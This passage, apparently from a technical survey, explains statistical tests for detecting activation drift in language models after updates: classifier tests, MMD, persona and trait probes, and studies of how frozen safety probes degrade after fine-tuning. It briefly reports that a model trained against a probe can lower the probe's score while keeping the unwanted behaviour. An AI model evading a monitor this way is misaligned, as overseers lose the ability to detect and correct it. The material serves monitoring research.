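Accuracy can mislead when the samples differ in size. With 900 reference vectors and 100 new ones, a classifier that always answers "reference" is right 90% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) therefore averages the error rates for the two samples, which gives this classifier an error of 50%. The paper also shows that even the best possible classifier can miss a real change when the sample sizes are unequal. In this example, it would answer "new" only where the density of the new distribution is more than nine times that of the reference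 distribution, and after a mild change there may be no such region. Lowering the cut-off for answering "new" from a probability of 50% to 10% solves the problem.

Accuracy is also easier to interpret than MMD. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) note in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the best possible accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. An accuracy of 58% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.16, allowing for sampling error.

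### Using the classifier's confidence

Most classifiers output a probability, but accuracy depends only on whether that probability is above or below 50%. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy therefore treats a near-certain answer the same as a borderline one, which makes the statistic much noisier. A test can instead compare the classifier's average score on the two samples.

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the log-odds. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a vector $x$ belongs to the reference sample, and let $f$ and $g$ be the densities of the reference and new distributions. With equally large samples, Bayes' theorem gives

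$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}.$$

The average log-odds over the reference sample therefore estimates the log-likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test when $f$ and $g$ are known. The classifier test approaches this optimal test as the samples grow, provided that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere, which Cai and colleagues call a somewhat strong assumption.

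In one of their simulations, two 100-dimensional distributions had the same means and covariances and differed only in one coordinate, which was exponential in the first and normal in the second. With 200 vectors per sample, the probability test with a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) did best, while MMD and the tests based on support vector machines failed to detect the difference. Some of its advantage over accuracy tests may come from using more of the data, since those tests used two-fold cross-validation.

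Liu and colleagues report more mixed results. The table shows the power of both kinds of classifier test and of MMD with a deep kernel on the three comparisons from the previous section.

| Comparison | Samples per side | Accuracy | Average score | Deep-kernel MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 26% | 40% | 40% |
| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits | 400 | 65% | 71% | 99.6% |
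| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 1,031 | 45% | 53% | 74% |

The average score did better than accuracy in all three rows, but with 5,000 collisions per side, accuracy did better, at 59% to 45%. On both sets of images, even the accuracy test had more power than MMD with a tuned Gaussian kernel.

### What splitting the data costs

Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, prove that the power of the accuracy test tends to one as the samples grow, for any classifier whose true accuracy stays a fixed amount above chance. They also compare a linear classifier, trained on half the data and tested on the other half, with variants of Hotelling's test, a multivariate t-test that uses all the data at once. For two high-dimensional normal distributions that differ only in their means, the classifier test has a relative efficiency of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$,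 or 0.564, so it needs about 1.77 times as many vectors for the same power. Holding back half the data accounts for a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and scoring each prediction only as right or wrong accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss from splitting the data. The tester divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. Every vector then contributes to the test, and no classifier scores a vector it was trained on. However, the five classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are not independent and the binomial calculation no longer applies.

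The solution is a permutation test that reshuffles all the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including training. Kim and colleagues also consider a faster version for a single split, which trains once and reshuffles only the test labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) explain that the faster version tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, whereas retraining tests whether it is possible to learn any classifier that does. Both tests keep the false positive rate at the chosen level.

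A random forest can be evaluated fairly on its own training data, because each tree trains on a random resample and about a third of the trees never use a given vector. Hediger and colleagues base their test on the predictions of those trees, called "out-of-bag" predictions, again with a permutation test. They report substantially more power than with a single split.

Without a separate test set, a test that relies on reshuffling the labels to correct for overfitting is still valid, but it can have no power. When activations have more coordinates than there are vectors, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling perfectly, so the real labels and the reshuffled ones all give 100% training accuracy.

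### How classifier tests relate to MMD

Both methods look for a function whose average differs between the two samples. MMD takes the best function that its kernel allows, while a classifier test learns one from the training set. Liu and colleagues show that the accuracy test is in fact a special case of MMD. If $s$ is the classifier's score and a positive score means "reference", the kernel that equals 1/4 when both scores are positive and 0 otherwise gives

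$$\mathrm{MMD} = \left|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

In the earlier example, the estimated MMD with this kernel is 0.08. Replacing the kernel with $s(x)s(y)$ gives the difference between average scores. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the deep kernel's advantage to its flexibility at test time. A classifier test applies a fixed function to the test set, whereas a deep kernel fixes only the features, and MMD then finds the best function of those features on the test set.

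A linear classifier gives each input the score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, so the average scores of the two samples differ by $w^\top(\mu_P - \mu_Q)$. If the means are equal, the average scores are equal for any weights. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier for activations, then learns weights close to zero, given enough data. In the previous section's example, a coordinate was −1 or 1 before an update and −3 or 3 afterwards. Logistic regression on that coordinate would stay at chance, but it would separate the two versions perfectly if the coordinate's square were added as an input.

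Training a classifier may be unnecessary if only a difference in means matters. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) applies a linear kernel to features from an already trained network, which makes the test fast and its large-sample null distribution exactly computable. Activations are already features of this kind. Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored test when the kind of difference that matters can be specified in advance, and a flexible classifier when the data are plentiful and structured but the difference is hard to specify. Hediger and colleagues say that random forests do well when single coordinates change, while kernel tests may be better when mainly the dependence between coordinates changes.

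### What the classifier reveals about a change

Drift classifiers and concept probes are often both logistic regressions on activations, but they learn from different labels. A probe for harmfulness learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless, while a drift classifier learns from examples labeled only "before" or "after". High accuracy from a drift classifier therefore shows that something changed, but not whether the change is related to harmfulness.

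The prompts to read first are those in the test set that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, just as one would start with the most extreme scores from MMD's witness function. Kim, Lee and Lei (2019), in *Global and local two-sample tests via regression*, develop formal tests for where two samples differ.

The classifier's weights can also help show how the two samples differ. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a classifier to separate photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the largest weights were around the eyebrows, smile lines and lips. Individual coordinates of an activation rarely have such an obvious meaning, so it is more useful to compare the whole weight vector with directions whose meaning is already known.

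However, the weights may not point in the direction the activations moved. For normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and an update raises the mean of the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, the best weights are proportional to 1 and −0.9. The second coordinate gets nearly as much weight as the first because it helps cancel the first one's noise. The difference in means is a better guide to how the activations moved.

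Describing a difference in words adds another risk of false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* checked how often descriptions of fine-tuned models mentioned a word that belonged to a different model. These errors were rare for most words, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it did not belong. Explanations of a drift classifier need the same kind of check, such as testing whether unrelated updates produce the same explanation.

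### Many tokens from one prompt

The binomial calculation assumes that the test vectors are independent, but vectors from the same prompt are not. Suppose a tester compares two months of traffic, with 20 prompts from each month and 100 token positions per prompt, and splits the 4,000 vectors at random. Each prompt will have vectors in both the training set and the test set, and these share a topic and much of their context. A flexible classifier can therefore learn to recognise each prompt and assign its month to its test vectors. Accuracy could approach 100% even if the model had not changed.

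Leakage between the training and test sets can also lower accuracy. If two identical models process the same prompts and each produces one vector per prompt, every prompt yields two identical vectors with opposite labels. When one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a nearest-neighbour classifier always mislabels the test vector. The same effect could hide the change caused by a small update.

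A grouped split avoids this problem by putting all the vectors from a prompt, under both versions of the model, in the same set, either training or test. As with reshuffling, prompts from the same conversation or template should stay together. A random split of this kind of data caused the false positive in Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad's check on arbitrarily divided subjects.

A grouped split stops the leakage but doesn't make the test vectors independent, because the classifier tends to be right or wrong on most tokens of a prompt together. If the 200 test vectors in the first example came from 10 prompts with 20 tokens each, and the correlation between results for tokens of the same prompt was 0.3, the variance of the accuracy would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as with independent vectors. The 200 vectors would then be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and an accuracy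 of 58% would be only 0.87 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.19 instead of 0.012.

The simplest way to handle this is to average the classifier's scores within each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. The permutation test should then group or pair the labels by prompt, as for MMD.

### Differences in length, template or sampling

A classifier uses whatever separates the samples most easily, which may be of no interest. If the new sample used a different prompt template, the template alone could explain perfect accuracy. Differences in response length can cause a similar problem when the vectors come from a model's own answers.

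In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text embedding model to identify which of four open models had written an answer, and it was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy was still 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting, so length and formatting were evidently not the main clues. Superficial features can still contribute, since the first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy, twice the level of chance.

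Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one unchanged model had produced with different sampling methods. The highest accuracy was 59.6%, which they describe as only marginally better than chance. In a drift test with 1,000 independent test answers, however, that accuracy would be six standard deviations above chance. A provider that changed only its sampling settings could therefore trigger a highly significant drift alarm.

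When both versions cannot be given the same text in the same template, a useful check is to train a second classifier on length and template alone. If it does as well as the first, the activations did not help tell the versions apart any better than length and template did.

A tester can also adjust for a nuisance variable such as length by weighting the new sample, as Lee and colleagues do. If answers of a certain length were twice as common before the update as after it, each new answer of that length gets a weight of 2, both in training and in the accuracy calculation. This becomes unreliable when the two samples barely overlap in length, because a few answers then get very large weights. Lee and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions, no valid test that adjusts for a continuous variable can have more power than its false positive rate. Adjusting for a handful of templates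 is easier, since the tester can compare old and new answers within each template.

Adjusting is not always right. If an update made the model write longer answers, the change in length may be part of the drift the tester wants to detect.

### Perfect accuracy after a harmless update

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used their test to judge image generators. It distinguished real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated ones looked, because all the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. The test became useful for ranking generators only when Lopez-Paz and Oquab replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

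The same thing can easily happen with activations. If one coordinate varies by about 0.01 between prompts and a harmless update shifts it by 0.1, a threshold on that coordinate separates the versions perfectly. Yet the shift may be tiny compared with the length of the whole vector and have no noticeable effect on the output. A classifier can even perfectly separate a model from a copy with rotated internal coordinates, although the two give exactly the same outputs.

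Once the classifier's accuracy reaches 100%, it can't be used to distinguish a small change from a large one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest limiting the size of the classifier's weights, or measuring how quickly its accuracy rises during training. For drift, it again helps to compare against a harmless update. If the classifier also reaches 100% on that update, the same score on a suspicious one is no evidence of harm.

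## Tracking probe scores

A drift classifier can detect any kind of change, but a tester who knows which kind would be worrying can choose a direction in activation space in advance. Projecting each activation onto that direction gives a single number, such as a harmfulness score, so the test only has to compare two sets of numbers.

### From contrasting prompts to a score

The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to make the model show the trait, make it show the opposite, and subtract. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, do this for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model that it is a safe,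 responsible AI, and another tells it that it has no safety constraints. Combining each system prompt with 30 questions gives 150 activations per side, one for the last token of each input at a chosen layer. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the two averages, the trait direction is

$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\|\bar h^+ - \bar h^-\|}.$$

To choose the layer, they added each candidate direction to the model's activations and looked for a layer where this strongly changed the answers without making them incoherent.

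The direction comes from the original model and stays fixed. At each later checkpoint $k$, Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations to get $\bar h^{(k)}$, and project the average onto the direction:

$$s^{(k)} = \bar h^{(k)} \cdot d, \qquad \Delta s^{(k)} = s^{(k)} - s^{(0)}.$$

Activation vectors were about 80 times as long in some of the models studied as in others, so $\Delta s^{(k)}$ was divided by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$ before the models were compared.

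For example, suppose activations have only two entries. They average (5, 6) on prompts that ask for the trait and (2, 2) on prompts that ask for its opposite. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If an update moves it to (2, 2), the score rises to 2.8.

A test needs the score of each prompt, not just the average. Suppose six neutral prompts go through both versions of the model and their scores change by 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. Swapping the labels "reference" and "new" within a prompt flips the sign of its change, so if the update had no effect, all 64 combinations of signs are equally likely. Only two of them give an average change of at least 0.5 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A paired t-test gives 0.0075. If the two samples come from different prompts,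 a two-sample t-test can compare the average scores, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also detect a change in their spread.

### What a fixed direction gains and loses

A result such as "the harmfulness score rose by half a standard deviation" is much easier to interpret than "the distributions differ". A test on probe scores also has good power to detect shifts along the probe's direction. With unpaired samples, about 64 prompts per side are enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation with 80% power at the 5% level, regardless of the activations' dimension.

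However, the test cannot detect changes perpendicular to the probe's direction. In the example, an update that added (4, −3) to every activation would move each one by 5 units, the distance between the two averages that defined the trait, but every score would stay the same because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. In general, a shift of length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ to the direction changes the average score by $L\cos\theta$. For a shift in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, $|\cos\theta|$ is typically about 1/64, so the average score would change by only about $L/64$.

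Tracking more traits helps a little. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts directions for 53 traits, but these cover only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a tester who checks all 53 scores has to correct for multiple comparisons.

### Persona vectors

The best-known directions of this kind are persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait and automates the rest. Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it from the activations to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

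Researchers usually compute persona vectors from the model's answers, whereas Nghiem and colleagues read activations at the last token of the input. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* describes the usual procedure as averaging activations over all the tokens of an answer, then taking the difference between answers that express the trait and answers that don't.

A shift in these averages therefore mixes the effect of new answers with that of a changed model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two. Let $a_0(x,y)$ and $a_\theta(x,y)$ be the average activations of the original and the fine-tuned model for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and let $y_0$ and $y_\theta$ be the answers they write. Then

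$$\mathbb{E}[a_\theta(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_0)] = \mathbb{E}[a_0(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_0)] + \mathbb{E}[a_\theta(x,y_\theta) - a_0(x,y_\theta)].$$

The first term on the right measures how much the answers changed, using the original model's activations to score both sets. The second measures the difference between the two models' scores on the same text, which can be large. For one fine-tuned model, the answers shifted only 0.06 standard deviations along the Assistant Axis (the direction for a model's default persona) when measured in the original model's activations, but 0.63 when measured in the fine-tuned model's own activations.

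A single persona vector seems to be a sensitive but not very specific alarm. Nghiem and colleagues used drift along an "evil" vector to predict which checkpoints showed emergent misalignment. This method missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

### Why a score can move

Suppose the average harmfulness score on neutral prompts rises after an update. To conclude that the model has become more harmful, we have to assume that the probe's direction measured harmfulness in the original model and still does in the updated one, and that the activations moved along this direction in particular.

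The first assumption can fail without any update. *Represented but misread* trained probes to tell AI-written from human-written newspaper articles, then applied them to short chat messages in the same models. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the probes tended to rank the messages in the wrong order. A probe may also respond mainly to particular words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that saw only the prompt's text. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, the probes did much better than the classifiers. On a second set of prompts, one of the four probes had almost no advantage.

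The second assumption fails if the model still represents harmfulness but in a different direction. The usual measure of how well a probe works is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Tsatsos works out what a rotation should do to it. If the two classes form equal, round, normally distributed clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle $\theta$, a frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. Its AUC therefore becomes

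$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{frozen}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{refitted}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a refitted AUC of 0.90, a turn of 30° lowers the frozen probe's AUC only to 0.87, but a turn of 60° lowers it to 0.74.

Rotations of that size may happen in practice. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model of 0.6 billion parameters with a version trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) on mathematics problems. The direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones turned by about 63° on average, but a refitted probe still separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The task was easy, since a classifier based on the words alone reached an AUC of 0.99.

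The third assumption fails if the update shifted every activation by roughly the same vector. The trait score will then move unless that vector is perpendicular to the trait direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found average shifts of this kind on ordinary text. Harmless training can also move activations the same way as harmful training. In two of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on school mathematics moved the trait scores in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but less far.

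### Labelled examples, refitted probes and control directions

Labelled examples help distinguish these explanations. Suppose that in the original model, harmful examples score 4 on average and harmless ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| Version of the model | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
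| Every activation offset | 5 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Representation moved away from the probe | 3 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Distinction itself became weaker | 3 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

An offset that raises both groups' scores equally leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the old alarm threshold wrong. Something similar happened when Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to successors trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The AUC on the second set of prompts changed by at most 0.042, yet the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42%.

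The cases in the last two rows give the same results with a frozen probe, and only refitting the probe tells them apart. If a refitted probe recovers the lost AUC, the information was still there. Refitting needs labels that are correct for the new model, which are easy to get for a property of the prompt and harder to get for a trait of the model. A prompt that asks how to build a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it. For a trait such as sycophancy, the tester has to collect and judge the new model's answers.

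A probe's AUC can fall even when the probe still works, because what the model represents as true has changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned models on invented documents about how an AI behaves, then applied truth probes from the unmodified models to statements about whether real and fictional things exist. In Qwen3-14B, the average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real also rose from 1% to 55%, so at least some of the fall may reflect a change in what the model represented as true. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC fell only to 0.82, although that model's answers also separated fact from fiction less well than before.

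Labelled prompts can't distinguish a general offset from a real change in a trait, because a model that became more harmful in every context would also score higher on every prompt. The standard way to induce a trait is to add its vector to all the activations. An offset isn't necessarily harmless. When *Narrow Finetuning* added the average shift it had found to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

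Control directions help show whether a shift is specific to one trait. If scores for formality and humour moved as far as the score for harmfulness, there is little reason to single out harmfulness. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven trait directions with seven unrelated ones of this kind, the share of dangerous checkpoints they missed rose from 1.8% to 36.9%. With random directions it was 43.9%. The original directions therefore seem to have captured more than general drift. Controls should come from the same extraction procedure as the trait directions, since a random direction captures so little of any shift that almost every trait would seem to have moved unusually far by comparison.

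All of these checks assume that nobody has trained the model against the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a fixed probe can learn to lower the probe's score while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

### How often frozen probes go stale

Duan measured how well frozen probes work after routine model updates. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to monitor four properties of a prompt. The harmfulness monitor looked for harmful requests, and the privacy monitor looked for personal information such as names and addresses. The refusal monitor used XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The fourth monitor used artificial templates to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes situations.

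Duan then quantized or fine-tuned the models in twelve ways and applied the unchanged probes to the new activations. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training subsample is a "cell". Duan could run only 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
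|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the original weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

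The contrast holds at any threshold between 0.03 and 0.07, with large drops in fewer than 7% of quantized cells and more than 35% of cells in each fine-tuned group. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

The percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because the cells come from only 21 updated models. Six of these are merged copies of other LoRA models in the study and behaved almost identically to them.

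The monitors also differed greatly.

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Median change | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they rely on a narrow, surface-level feature, and because some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the model handles personal information. The starting AUC probably matters too, since the monitors rank in the same order by AUC and by stability. Under the rotation formula above, a probe that starts at 0.848 loses 0.05 after rotating about 36°, while one that starts at 0.993 needs about 50°. The refusal probes may therefore have moved more than their scores suggest.

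A small fall in AUC can also come with a larger fall in detection rate. The harmfulness monitor's median AUC fell by only 0.024, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell by 10 percentage points.

### Repairing a stale probe

Most of the information the probe had lost was still in the activations. In 42 cells where Duan refitted the probe on the updated model, refitting recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC.

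Refitting needs labels, so Duan also tried a method that doesn't. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fits a map $A$ that takes each new activation back towards its old counterpart, and applies the old probe to $A h^{\text{new}}$. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 were not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it back above 0.70, which is fairly lenient, but typical results were much better. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing each new activation with the old one from the same prompt.

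Aligning two sets of activations more closely doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer better. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different models and found that flexible maps matched the shared examples more closely than rigid rotations did, but that probes transferred less well with the flexible maps.

Realignment is suitable for a monitor that reads prompts but risky for one that tracks the model's own traits. If fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic on every prompt, mapping its activations back to their old positions could remove the shift that the monitor should report.

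In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) made probes less fragile by training them on the angles between each activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. They tested this with XSTest on two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC. Probes that combined anchor angles across six layers lost 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3-billion-parameter model and at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter one. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model did not reliably reduce these losses.

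### Probes that survive a rotation

Tsatsos reached a more reassuring result. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model.

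The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. The frozen probes' AUC on XSTest started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a refitted probe, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation formula predicts. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

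To test whether the safety direction was special, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In the distilled models, most of these rotated by similar amounts. The angle of rotation also did not predict how the AUC changed, so a tester can't use it alone to decide whether a probe still works.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a clearer loss when they followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding problems. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks for one name's task. A probe reads the correct task from the activations. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, far less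 than in Duan's study. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between the two probes does not show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples of one class above examples of the other, and that ranking can stay correct after the representations have moved a fair amount. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe picks one of 25 tasks, so it depends on many directions at once.

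The choice of property also matters. Tsatsos used XSTest, the source of Duan's most stable monitor, so the two studies largely agree on those prompts. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, but their frozen probes lost much more. Similar prompts and similar kinds of fine-tuning can evidently give different results.

The studies also read the activations at different places. Duan reads the final prompt token, which comes at the end of a chat template, just before the model starts to answer. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the raw text, with no template. *Represented but misread* gives some reason to think this matters. Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled judgements about who wrote a text changed the model's answers but had little effect on probes that read the text's own tokens. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found larger losses for probes that read the model's responses (0.082) than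 for those that read the prompt (0.030).

Tsatsos may also have benefited from using the layer where the base model separated the classes best. Duan included six fixed depths, and many of the losses came from particular combinations of monitor and layer.

The amount of training explains little of the difference in how well probes hold up. Distillation on 800,000 examples barely affected Tsatsos's probes, while training on a few hundred examples of refusals damaged Bakker and Louizos's. The type of training does not fully explain the difference either. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new. Nabi found a large rotation after reinforcement learning, but he compared the base model with a public checkpoint trained by someone else, so other differences between the two may have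 contributed.

None of these studies varied the factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. The safest policy is to keep a labelled set of prompts and rerun the frozen probe on it after every fine-tuning. A team with too many monitors to check at once can start with those likely to degrade most. Duan found that information available before an update, such as the layer and the probe's original AUC, predicts fairly well which ones these will be.

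## Why many dimensions weaken the tests

MMD and classifier tests use the whole activation vector, unlike a test on probe scores. They lose power as the number of dimensions grows if the change stays the same size, because every extra dimension adds noise.

### Easy to estimate, hard to test

MMD has a reputation for coping well with high dimension, partly because of a result by Gretton and colleagues: the error in estimating it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the dimension. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, explain why this doesn't guarantee a good test. A small error only helps if the quantity itself is larger, and MMD shrinks as the dimension grows. Take two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions with variance 1 in every direction and means a distance $L$ apart. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth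 $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{L^2}{(\sigma^2+2)\,(1+2/\sigma^2)^{d/2}}.$$

The median heuristic sets $\sigma^2$ to about $2d$, so the squared MMD falls in proportion to $1/d$. With a much smaller bandwidth, it falls exponentially in $d$. Under the median heuristic, the squared MMD for $L = 0.5$ and 4,096 dimensions is about 0.00002. An estimator that always returned zero would be off by only that much, but it would be useless as a test because it could never detect drift.

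Whether power falls with dimension also depends on how the change grows as dimensions are added. If the mean moves by 1 in the first coordinate only, extra coordinates add nothing but noise. If it moves by 1 in every coordinate, each extra coordinate adds evidence, and the change becomes easier to detect. Two papers led by Gretton used different set-ups without justifying the choice. Reddi and colleagues point out that one used the second set-up in an experiment where dimension barely affected power. The other used the first, and power fell quickly.

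Reddi and colleagues therefore propose comparing tests on "fair alternatives", pairs of distributions whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence stays constant as the dimension grows. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio, or roughly how much evidence each vector would give about its source to someone who knew both distributions exactly. For the normal distributions above, it is $L^2/2$. Shifting the mean by 1 in a single coordinate is a fair alternative because the divergence is 0.5 in any dimension. Shifting it by 1 in every coordinate is not, because the divergence is $d/2$ and grows with the dimension.

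In simulations with fair alternatives, MMD's power fell as dimension increased at every bandwidth tried, both for a shift in the mean and for a change in the variance of one coordinate. The median heuristic was the best bandwidth choice for shifted normal distributions with a Gaussian kernel, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

### The same shift in 4,096, seven and one dimensions

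At that point the evidence was mostly experimental, and *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) noted that there was no theory of MMD's power in high dimension. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) supplied a theory for differences in means in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*. They proved that a Gaussian kernel with a large enough bandwidth has the same power as a linear kernel, which is much easier to analyse.

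Let $\delta$ be the difference in means, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of both distributions and $n$ the number of vectors per sample. With a linear kernel, the estimated squared MMD averages $\|\delta\|^2$. If nothing has changed, it averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}/n$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. Measured in standard deviations of this null statistic, the signal is

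$$\frac{n\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}.$$

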